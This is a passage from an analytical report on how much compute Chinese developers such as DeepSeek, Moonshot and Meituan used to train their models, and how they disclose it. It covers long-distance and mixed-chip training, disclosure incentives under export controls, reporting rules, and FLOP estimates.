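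V3 shows how much data this involves. DeepSeek's batches held about 63 million tokens, and its published training speed implies about 20 seconds per step. Suppose DeepSeek had put half of the chips in another city. Each half would hold a full copy of the model, process half of each batch and send the other half the changes it computed for all 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that is 1.34 terabytes in each direction about every 20 seconds.

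A December 2025 test on a Chinese research network gives a realistic long-distance speed. The test moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou province to Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Tom's Hardware reported a distance of about 1,000 km and a speed close to 100 Gbps.

| Link between the two halves | Speed (Gbps) | Time to exchange one update |
|---|---|---|
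| DeepSeek's own network, all 1,024 links at once | about 410,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| Alibaba's link between its H800 and H20 clusters | 200 | 54 seconds |
| Guizhou to Hubei test | 100 | 107 seconds |
| Link between the three clusters in Li and colleagues' tests | 20 | 9 minutes |
| Typical home upload | 0.06 | 2 days |

At 100 Gbps, the exchange would take more than five times as long as the arithmetic. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, pre-training would have lasted more than eleven months instead of 54 days. And this is the least demanding way to divide the work. Within each half, the chips hold different experts and constantly pass tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic even on its own fast network, so its engineers arranged for the two to overlap.

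A fast enough private link solves the problem. For V3, about 10,700 Gbps would cut the exchange to one second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examined a much larger case, a single run across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres, and the signal delay would be about 24 milliseconds. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

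In a similar test, China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 120 km of fibre with more than 95% of the efficiency of a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. The director of the research network used in the telescope test says the network, which spans 40 cities, lets scattered computing centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre, Gizmodo reported. That may be true for some jobs, but at 100 Gbps it could not be true for V3 trained in the ordinary way.

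A state telecoms company or a large cloud provider could therefore realistically link sites inside China. A start-up that rents one hall in Malaysia and another in Guizhou is unlikely to have such a link between them.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The alternative is to exchange updates less often. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, introduced the best-known method. Each cluster, or "island", gets a copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for several hundred steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes, uses the result to update a shared copy of the model and sends that copy back to every island.

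With eight islands and an exchange every 500 steps, the method cut communication by a factor of 500. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained normally with the same compute. In the V3 example, the two halves would exchange data about once every 2.8 hours. The 100 Gbps link would add about 1% to the training time, and a 20 Gbps link would add about 5%.

The largest model in that paper had only 400 million parameters, and researchers disagree about how much the method reduces model quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one island to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the compute. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, found no meaningful loss with eight islands on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its version of the method also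 lets islands train without waiting for each other. In one test, the islands used two generations of Google's own chips, and the slowest island ran 18% slower than the fastest. The model performed about as well as when every island waited, and no computing time was wasted.

Start-ups have trained larger models by pooling computers over the internet. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that around 20 participants contributed eight B200s each, and compares the result to a good model of 2023 or 2024. By the common approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of what V3's pre-training took.

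Orion-100B later set the record for size with 100 billion parameters. It ran on 48 Nvidia A100s in five American data centres at roughly 65% of the speed of a single site, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. But the parameter count overstates the size of the run, because 48 A100s working for a hundred days at 35% utilisation would do only about a tenth of Covenant's arithmetic. Its developer, Macrocosmos, says DiLoCo-style runs are limited because every participant needs enough memory for the whole model (Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*).

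A Chinese developer with three or four rented clusters would have an easier task than these start-ups, because it would have few clusters to coordinate and plenty of memory on each. It could plausibly pre-train a large model this way. But the models in these tests are less than a twentieth of K3's size, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have tried this on a flagship model.

### Mixing chips from different makers

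A developer short of Nvidia chips might also want to add Huawei chips to the same pre-training run. The obvious problem is that the chips run at different speeds. Li and colleagues list 989 trillion operations per second for the H800, 313 trillion for the A910X and 96 trillion for the Iluvatar chip. If every chip got an equal share of each step, the H800s would spend about 90% of the time waiting for the Iluvatar chips. Giving the slower chips less work helps, but they also have less memory, which limits how the developer can divide the model.

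Differences in software are harder to reconcile. *H2* (2025) points out that each maker has its own programming tools and its own library for exchanging data between chips. Averaging the updates is a simple sum on one maker's chips, but doing it across different makers' chips requires code that works on all of them, which *HetCCL* (2026) describes as a challenge. The chips also may not support the same number formats. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly, according to Cunningham.

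Researchers have made some progress in combining chips from different makers. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, though only with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. H2 covers more than 1,000 chips from several makers. Other work combines chips from a single maker, which share software. *ETH* (2026), for example, mixed versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B in one set of tests and two types of Nvidia chip in another.

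Tom's Hardware's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* carried an unconfirmed report of a Chinese model trained across several data centres and types of GPU. But Cunningham finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model on several makers' chips. It makes more sense for most developers to keep their best uniform cluster for pre-training and use the rest for experiments, rollouts, synthetic data and tests.

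### How this distorts estimates

Someone who finds a cluster may therefore be seeing only one stage of a model's training. Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, and its power use limits how many chips can be running. Neither shows whether the chips are pre-training a model, generating answers for reinforcement learning or serving customers. If Alibaba had put the two parts of its 3,000-GPU job in different buildings, an observer of the building that updated the weights would have seen only a sixth of the GPUs.

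Even complete records from a single provider have the same weakness. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates computers, reports a reinforcement-learning run on 512 H200s for about five days, or roughly 61,440 GPU-hours. An accurate invoice for that run would not include the pre-training of the 397-billion-parameter model it started from. Post-training is also no longer small enough to ignore. This one run used about twelve times the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training.

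Splitting the work could also weaken the new American licence rule. If the threshold of 12 million TPP applies to each data centre separately, a developer could rent 333 B200s at each of nine sites and have about as many GPUs as DePue's best estimate for K3's cluster. Pre-training across the nine sites would require something like DiLoCo, but generating answers for reinforcement learning would not, so developers are more likely to use small, scattered rentals for that.

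Anyone can continue training a released model from its published weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The resulting models can accurately be described as trained on Ascend, but most of what they learned came from DeepSeek's earlier pre-training. Similar wording has caused confusion about V4 itself, because Huawei did not specify which stage of V4's training used its chips. A model can also carry traces of more than one type of hardware, such as the Hopper and Blackwell traces in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code. An estimate of the training that went into a model built on someone else's weights has to include the original pre-training, but adding such estimates into a national total would count the same pre-training more than once.

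## What do Chinese developers disclose, and why do they hold back?

A developer could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing a few numbers, as DeepSeek did in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the chip (Nvidia's H800), the size of the cluster (2,048 GPUs), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens), the total time (2.788 million GPU-hours) and the cost ($5.576 million). When DeepSeek described the pre-training of its V4 models in 2026, it gave the amount of text but none of the other figures.

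### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek estimated the $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, although it described the cluster as its own. At $4 an hour, the figure would have been $11.2 million. The figure leaves out salaries and data, and DeepSeek stated that it also excluded earlier research and trial experiments.

DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 is a better guide than its dollar figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's design that training should have taken about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly a tenth less than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour. The close match in hours makes DeepSeek's account plausible but doesn't prove it, because nobody outside the company can confirm how many tokens V3 was trained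 on.

DeepSeek's figure for V3's post-training, 5,000 GPU-hours, covers especially little of the work involved. In that stage, the company distilled V3 partly from a model in its R1 series, which reasons at length before it answers, and the 5,000 hours are unlikely to include that model's own training. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that training the published R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours. It also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work.

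*Olmo 3* deliberately reports how long each stage took instead of a single dollar figure. In one post-training step, the developers tried four learning rates (settings for how far the weights move at each update), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to about 37,000 GPU-hours, seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's post-training, even though Olmo 3 is a far smaller model.

Many readers missed these exclusions and took $5.6 million as the cost of building a frontier model from scratch. They often applied the figure to R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Commentators attributed R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning and ingenuity under export controls, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases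 of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

V3's sparse design, which DeepSeek published in full, can also account for nearly the whole gap in GPU-hours between V3 and a large American model, without any hidden chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. Llama also uses about eleven times as many weights for every token, 405 billion to V3's 37 billion, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text.

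Some people have made the opposite mistake and doubted that DeepSeek ever gave a cost. In a test included in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an automated fact-checker assessed the statement that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The checker caught the thousandfold error in the hours, but it wrongly described the $5.6 million as a community estimate absent from DeepSeek's paper. The final reviewer endorsed the verdict without correcting this.

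### What the newer reports contain

The table compares what DeepSeek and Moonshot published about two generations of their models.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | 671 billion, 37 billion | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 33 trillion | Not given |
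| Training chip | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800 | Not given for pre-training | Not given |
| Number of chips | 2,048 | Not given | Not given for pre-training | Not given |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | Not given | Not given for pre-training | Not given |
| Location | Not given | Not given | Not given for pre-training | Not given |
| Provider | DeepSeek's own cluster | Not given | Not given for pre-training | Not given |

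DeepSeek remains very open about method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives batch sizes, learning rates and the number of experts in each layer. It also describes a scheme for passing tokens between experts, which DeepSeek tested on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. DeepSeek measured the scheme's speed-up on inference and on generating answers for reinforcement learning, and the code it released is for Nvidia chips. Neither the tests nor the code shows which chips DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.

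The missing GPU-hour total matters more for V4 than it would have for V3. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll V3's training back to an earlier version. V4's training was unstable, and engineers sometimes had to roll it back and repeat work. DeepSeek considered the overall overhead of its eventual fix negligible, but didn't say how much time was lost in total. An outsider who estimates V4's training compute from its size and the amount of training text will therefore leave out the repeated work.

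Moonshot AI withheld more. Its launch post promised further details of K3's training in a technical report, which it published with the weights. The report is 47 pages long, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, and contains a lot of engineering detail. For instance, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which the model attempts tasks, during reinforcement learning and testing, and it could save the state of one in 133 milliseconds. But Nvidia's model card for K3 lists the size of the text and image training data as "Undisclosed".

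Moonshot did name some chips, but for tasks other than training. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that K3 optimised GPU code on H200s and on chips from other makers. Moonshot used an Nvidia L20 to test a compiler that K3 had written, and an H20 to measure the speed of its new attention software.

DeepSeek and Moonshot became less open about their hardware. Moonshot had named its training chip as recently as K2, which it trained on H800s in groups of eight, as InfoQ (2025) reported. Other developers still published some training details. Z.ai gave a token count of 28.5 trillion for GLM-5 in February 2026, and Alibaba had given about 36 trillion for Qwen3 the year before. Meituan disclosed more about hardware than either, stating what type of chip it used to train LongCat-2.0. DeepSeek did not disclose where it trained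 V3, even in its unusually full account of the model.

### The Hugging Face audit

A larger sample gives an idea of how normal this silence is. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for the training hardware of 3,876 of the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, as of early May 2026. Most of the team work for Hugging Face.

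For each model, a program collected the model card (the page describing the model) and any linked paper or code, then searched them for the names of chips and chip software. A strong signal, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, could be enough to decide the answer. Where the signals were weak, the program passed the text to a language model, which had to give a definite answer.

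The program found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 models, or 41%, and no sign of any hardware for at least 40%. Z.ai was the only better-known developer whose own training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Ríos and colleagues found no statement in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports linking its training to Ascend, though press reports have often made that link.

Both headline shares are rough. A paper may mention CUDA because its software runs on Nvidia chips, even if the model was trained on another company's chips. A rule that counts such mentions could have given K3 an Nvidia label for the H20 and H200 tests in its report, although Moonshot never stated what it trained K3 on. The program also did not track some chip makers, such as Cerebras, and Ríos and colleagues note that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. The developer of a model with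 no signal may therefore have disclosed the hardware elsewhere.

The audit also provides little evidence about frontier models in particular, because downloads favour small models that people can run themselves, and a single popular family can fill many places in the list. The published 40% covers all countries together at one moment, so it cannot show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, or less than they used to. The program looked only for the make of chip. Far more than 40% would have failed if it had also looked for how many chips a developer used and for how long.

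The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on a hundred yes-or-no questions about how they build and release models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the questions were tougher and the index added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both scored below the average, as did OpenAI and Meta. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

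### Legal risk

The most obvious reason not to name a training chip is that it might be illegal to have. A Chinese company that wrote in a technical report that it had trained on B300s in China would be giving the US government a written admission.

The chips Moonshot chose to name fit this explanation well. The H20, H200 and L20 all have a possible lawful route into China, as did the H800s that DeepSeek and Moonshot named for earlier models. Nobody has reported a lawful route for the Blackwell data-centre chips that Moonshot allegedly trained on.

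Legal risk cannot fully explain why developers hold back, because until November 2026 most lawyers and data-centre companies thought it lawful to rent Blackwells abroad. A developer that had trained in Malaysia could have said so without admitting a crime. The omission about V4 is also ambiguous, because DeepSeek might have made it whether it used its lawful early stock or newer chips.

### Protecting suppliers

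A developer that lawfully rents computing power might keep quiet about it to protect the data centre's owner. Data-centre owners depend on Nvidia for their next chips, and the US government can add them to the entity list or refuse them licences. Chinese cloud companies, many of which also do business abroad, have more to lose than the start-ups they serve.

If Moonshot named its computing providers in a technical report, those providers would have to answer sensitive questions about every model, as Alibaba has already had to do. According to Rambler's *Moonshot получила доступ к кластеру из 20 тысяч чипов Nvidia*, Bloomberg's sources described an Alibaba cluster of about 20,000 Hopper-generation chips that supplies much of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models. Alibaba called the claim that it had supplied H200s to Moonshot unfounded.

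This would explain why developers omit the location and the provider even when they name the chip. But a developer can disclose its GPU count or total GPU-hours without identifying any supplier, as DeepSeek did for V3.

### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese developers also have reasons at home not to advertise their use of American chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Moonshot as having got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls. A company in that position would offend both governments by disclosing which chips it used. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) praises K3's "self-developed" architecture and its efficiency but doesn't mention chips.

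Yet Moonshot named the H20 even though Chinese officials have discouraged companies from using it. Asianet Newsable relays a report that Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to serve K3, and that customers wait up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. Officials presumably know that Moonshot uses H20s and tolerate it. American law therefore looks like a stronger reason for Moonshot's silence than pressure from Beijing.

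The preference does give developers a reason to announce the use of domestic chips, as Meituan did for LongCat-2.0 and Z.ai did for an image model. *SLAI T-Rex* even has Ascend in its title, though the paper covers only post-training. A company that had pre-trained a flagship model entirely on Huawei chips would have reason to publicize it, so a leading developer that makes no such claim probably used Nvidia chips for at least most of pre-training. This inference is only moderately strong, because the US warning about Huawei's Ascend chips gives companies with foreign business some reason to keep quiet about using those too.

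### Ordinary secrecy

American companies hold back the same facts, even though they have no export controls to fear. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Ríos and colleagues note that reports link both OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model. They also cite an Epoch AI database that records the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models.

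If developers with nothing to hide are usually silent, silence is poor evidence that a particular developer broke the law. A sudden change in what a developer discloses is better evidence, and so is an odd choice of what to omit. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, architectures and much of their training software, which rivals can copy directly. The name of a chip is worth much less to a competitor, so it is hard to see why a company would withhold it to protect commercial secrets while publishing the rest.

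Secrecy is a better explanation for K3's missing token count. The choice and amount of training text are among the things competitors most want to know. The token count would also let them estimate K3's compute and test Moonshot's claim that K3 makes 2.5 times better use of training than K2 did. Moonshot also has a commercial reason to avoid awkward questions about cost. It charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts these prices with the discount prices that made R1 famous.

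DeepSeek's experience may also have discouraged disclosure. It published an unusually complete set of figures for V3, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some critics refused to believe them. A developer that cannot prove its figures gains little trust by publishing them, and it gives investigators information they can use.

Legal risk to Moonshot and its suppliers best explains why the company changed what it disclosed about its training chips between K2 and K3. The evidence for this motive is thinner for DeepSeek. It is impossible to tell from published documents alone whether a company leaves out its training chip because it fears American penalties or because it wants to protect a supplier, since both motives would lead to the same omission.

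### Who has to report compute, and to whom

No American rule requires a Chinese developer to publish its training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to a general reporting duty. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. In January 2024 the department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The department had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

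California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold to determine which developers it covers. As enacted, it requires them to publish safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, but not to publish a compute figure. The November 2026 federal rule on remote access applies to chip sellers and data centres, not developers.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to record how much compute, time and energy its training took. They must give this record on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act does not list the make of chip or the location of the data centre among the required details. The record is confidential, but developers must publish a summary of their training data.

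Open-source models are exempt from the compute record unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model passes this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. At six operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro's pre-training comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. The Act counts all training, so post-training could easily put V4-Pro above it. K3 would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. Neither developer has published the figures needed to tell whether its model passes the threshold.

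Chinese rules focus on content. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must cooperate with inspections by the Cyberspace Administration and other regulators. On request, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. A regulator could presumably get the token count that Moonshot has not made public. The measures do not list chips or compute among the things companies must explain.

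A Chinese financial rule has revealed more about chips than any of these AI rules. Chinese companies must enter the details of loan agreements in a database run by the central bank's credit unit, according to *文件显示月之暗面在中国租用英伟达顶级AI晶片*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. Records of Moonshot's disputed B300 rental came to light because a Beijing bank had entered two loan agreements it had made with the servers' owner. Bloomberg asked the companies for comment on 3 November, and afterwards the entry no longer mentioned Moonshot. Moonshot told Bloomberg that it had no current business with the servers' owner and had never taken part in or authorised the loans. The database exists to show lenders who owes what, so it covers only hardware bought with borrowed money.

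## How closely can training compute be calculated from a published model?

One way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply its active parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and their utilisation. Outsiders can do both calculations for only a few leading Chinese models, including V3. For most newer ones they lack the token count, the hardware figures or both.

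### Where the six comes from

When a model processes a token, the chip multiplies each active weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. The chip then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. For each weight, this backward pass calculates how much the weight contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six per weight.

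Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, uses the same rule. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the experts that process each token. Using V3's total parameters instead would overstate its compute by a factor of eighteen. The token count should be the number of tokens processed in training, which can exceed the size of the dataset because text used twice counts twice. Updating the weights adds very little compute, because DeepSeek did it only once per batch of 63 million tokens.

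The rule leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Comparing tokens takes arithmetic that involves no weights and grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on passages of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the published design implies that the comparisons add roughly an eighth to the rule's estimate, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Estimates in this field usually leave out this addition, as do the figures below unless noted.

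### The check on DeepSeek-V3

V3's pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. An H800 is rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the chips would have done 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated from the parameters and tokens is 35% of that.

This utilisation is plausible. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, because that chip has slower memory and links than the H100.

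But DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which the H800 processes faster. Training takes the same number of operations in either format, so the compute does not change, but it is a smaller share of what the chips could have done. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit speed at 1,513 trillion FLOP per second. Chips of this generation nominally do 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed, which would make the figure 1,978 trillion.

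| Rated speed used (trillion FLOP/s) | V3's implied utilisation | V3's compute if someone had only the GPU-hours and assumed 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,513 (8-bit) | 23% | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 1,978 (8-bit) | 17% | 6.6 × 10^24 |

As the last column shows, an outsider who knew only V3's GPU-hours could misestimate its training compute by a factor of two by pairing a utilisation typical of 16-bit training with an 8-bit speed. Neither 8-bit row describes V3 exactly, because DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

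This check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, as did the earlier estimate of V3's GPU-hours from its design, but it would expose a gross understatement of the hours. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at 92% of even the higher 8-bit peak speed, which is not credible. With one million hours, they would have had to run at 46% of that peak, which is high but not absurd.

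### Why utilisation is hard to guess

A developer can change utilisation considerably without changing the model's compute. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report from China Telecom's AI laboratory, gives examples from a model that the laboratory is pre-training on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Dividing the work so that groups of layers no longer had to wait for each other raised throughput by 16%. A version with fewer but wider layers trained about 10% faster than a deeper one. The laboratory also stopped background tasks from competing with training for the servers' CPUs. This gained only 1% to 2% on a 512-chip cluster but 5% to 10% on the full one, because in a large cluster one late machine delays many others.

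Failures add uncertainty because a cluster does no useful training while engineers restart it. Cunningham estimated how long 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would take to complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's. The estimates ranged from 33 to 146 days for the same amount of compute, depending only on the assumed utilisation and lost time.

For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count the model's operations when it has enough information for either method. Using GPU-hours alone, Denain and Wu's range of utilisation would put V3's training compute between 1.4 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When the estimate is calculated from parameters and tokens instead, the main uncertainty is whether to include the extra eighth for attention. The hardware method is more useful for judging whether a developer's account is possible, as with LongCat-2.0.

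### LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 30 June 2026. It activates about 48 billion of them for an average token, with a range of 33 billion to 56 billion depending on the text. According to Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens. The compute is therefore at least 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, three times V3's. Cunningham reached the same figure.

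In its launch post, quoted in Nugraha's *LongCat 2.0* (2026), Meituan said it pre-trained the model on "over 50K AI ASICs", which are chips designed for one kind of work. The post does not name a chip maker, and Nugraha notes that it never uses the words "domestic", "China" or "Chinese". The claim that the chips were domestic comes from a company statement reported in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

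In the launch post, Meituan's engineers complained that their accelerators had "significantly less per-device memory" than the 80 GB of an H800. Cunningham argues that this rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB, and the newer 950 series, which has at least 112 GB. The complaint suggests that they used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or a similar chip from another Chinese maker.

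Another detail suggests that Meituan used Huawei's Ascend 910C. Meituan grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines. If each machine held eight chips, a full superpod had 384, and *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) described a Huawei system called CloudMatrix that joins exactly 384 Ascend 910Cs. The memory figure may also fit this chip. A 910C consists of two processors in one package, each with 64 GB of memory, and software can treat each processor as a separate device. If Meituan's engineers counted that way, "per-device memory" would be 64 GB on a 910C as well, and the 50,000 ASICs might be 25,000 packages. The memory figure is good evidence against an Nvidia H800 or any newer Nvidia chip, but it doesn't show which Huawei chip Meituan used, or whether the chips came from Huawei at all.

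The hardware method can test whether the account is consistent. The Ascend chip in Li and colleagues' mixed-cluster tests is rated at 313 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 of these chips would need 25 days of uninterrupted running to perform 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham assumes that, because of failures and restarts, the cluster was productive 40% to 75% of the time, which increases the total to between 33 and 62 days. Cunningham's base case is about 33 days, or 1.7 million accelerator-days.

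Meituan's published total fits the estimate above if an apparent mistake in its unit is corrected. The model card that Meituan posted before the weights were ready put pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", but Nugraha quotes the card as saying "millions of accelerator-days", which is 24 times as much. Even ten million accelerator-hours would require each chip to do about 280 trillion useful operations per second, or 90% of the rated speed assumed above, so Meituan must have meant "days" if its chips were of this class. Millions of accelerator-days is also more consistent with slow chips than fast ones, because 50,000 full 910Cs at the same utilisation would have needed only 0.7 to 1.3 million.

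Meituan's previous model allows another rough comparison. It had about 27 billion active parameters and processed more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days on "tens of thousands" of accelerators, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). If there were 20,000 to 30,000 accelerators, each did between 40 and 60 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 50,000 chips would have finished LongCat-2.0 in five to eight weeks.

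This arithmetic shows only that the training run was feasible. About 3,000 Nvidia B200s at 35% utilisation could do the same 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks, and the parameter and token counts would be the same. DePue's failure to find any trace of Nvidia chips in the weights is better evidence against their use.

Nobody outside Meituan has confirmed the number of chips, and the company has not published the length of the run, the failure rate or the time lost to recovery. Its launch post contradicts itself on the size of the cluster. In one place it refers to tens of thousands of superpods, but 50,000 chips would fill only about 130 superpods of the size it describes. The utilisation is also uncertain. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, relays a figure of over 30%, but Cunningham says Meituan disclosed none and takes 30% from a Huawei training run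 on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

China Telecom's report makes Meituan's claim somewhat easier to believe, because it shows that at least one other Chinese organisation has kept thousands of Huawei chips working on a single pre-training run. The report names the chip, gives the cluster's size, and describes a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The cluster has about a sixth as many chips as Meituan's, but at 30% utilisation it could process about 1.6 trillion tokens a day.

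### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI disclosed that K3 has 104 billion active parameters but not how many tokens it was trained on. Outsiders can therefore estimate only the compute per trillion tokens of pre-training, which is about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Cunningham borrowed LongCat-2.0's figure of 35 trillion training tokens, a reasonable guess because Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have disclosed between 28.5 and 36 trillion for recent models. The formula then gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham published a figure about a tenth higher, 2.4 × 10^25, and left the detailed calculation to a companion article. The difference is about what including attention might add, though it could have another cause.

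| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Training text (trillion tokens) | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-Flash | about 27 | over 20 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 48 | over 35 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3, low assumption | 104 | 20 (assumed) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
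| Kimi K3, middle assumption | 104 | 35 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K3, high assumption | 104 | 50 (assumed) | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Twenty trillion tokens would be a modest increase on the 15.5 trillion reported in *Kimi K2*, and fifty trillion would be well above anything else in the table. K3's pre-training compute therefore probably lies between 1.2 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or four to ten times K2's. That range is narrow enough for many purposes, such as comparing K3 with regulatory thresholds. Its low end is about a quarter above the EU's threshold, and its high end is less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's executive order.

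The hardware method cannot narrow the range, because Moonshot has not published the length of the run either. DePue considers a cluster of 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs most likely. If these were GB300s running at 35% utilisation, they would need three to five months for 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is plausible because Moonshot released K3 a year after K2, but the training times for 20 trillion and 50 trillion tokens are also plausible.

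### What the formula misses

The formula covers a single pre-training run in which nothing goes wrong. It leaves out the work before and after that run, which may be small or very large.

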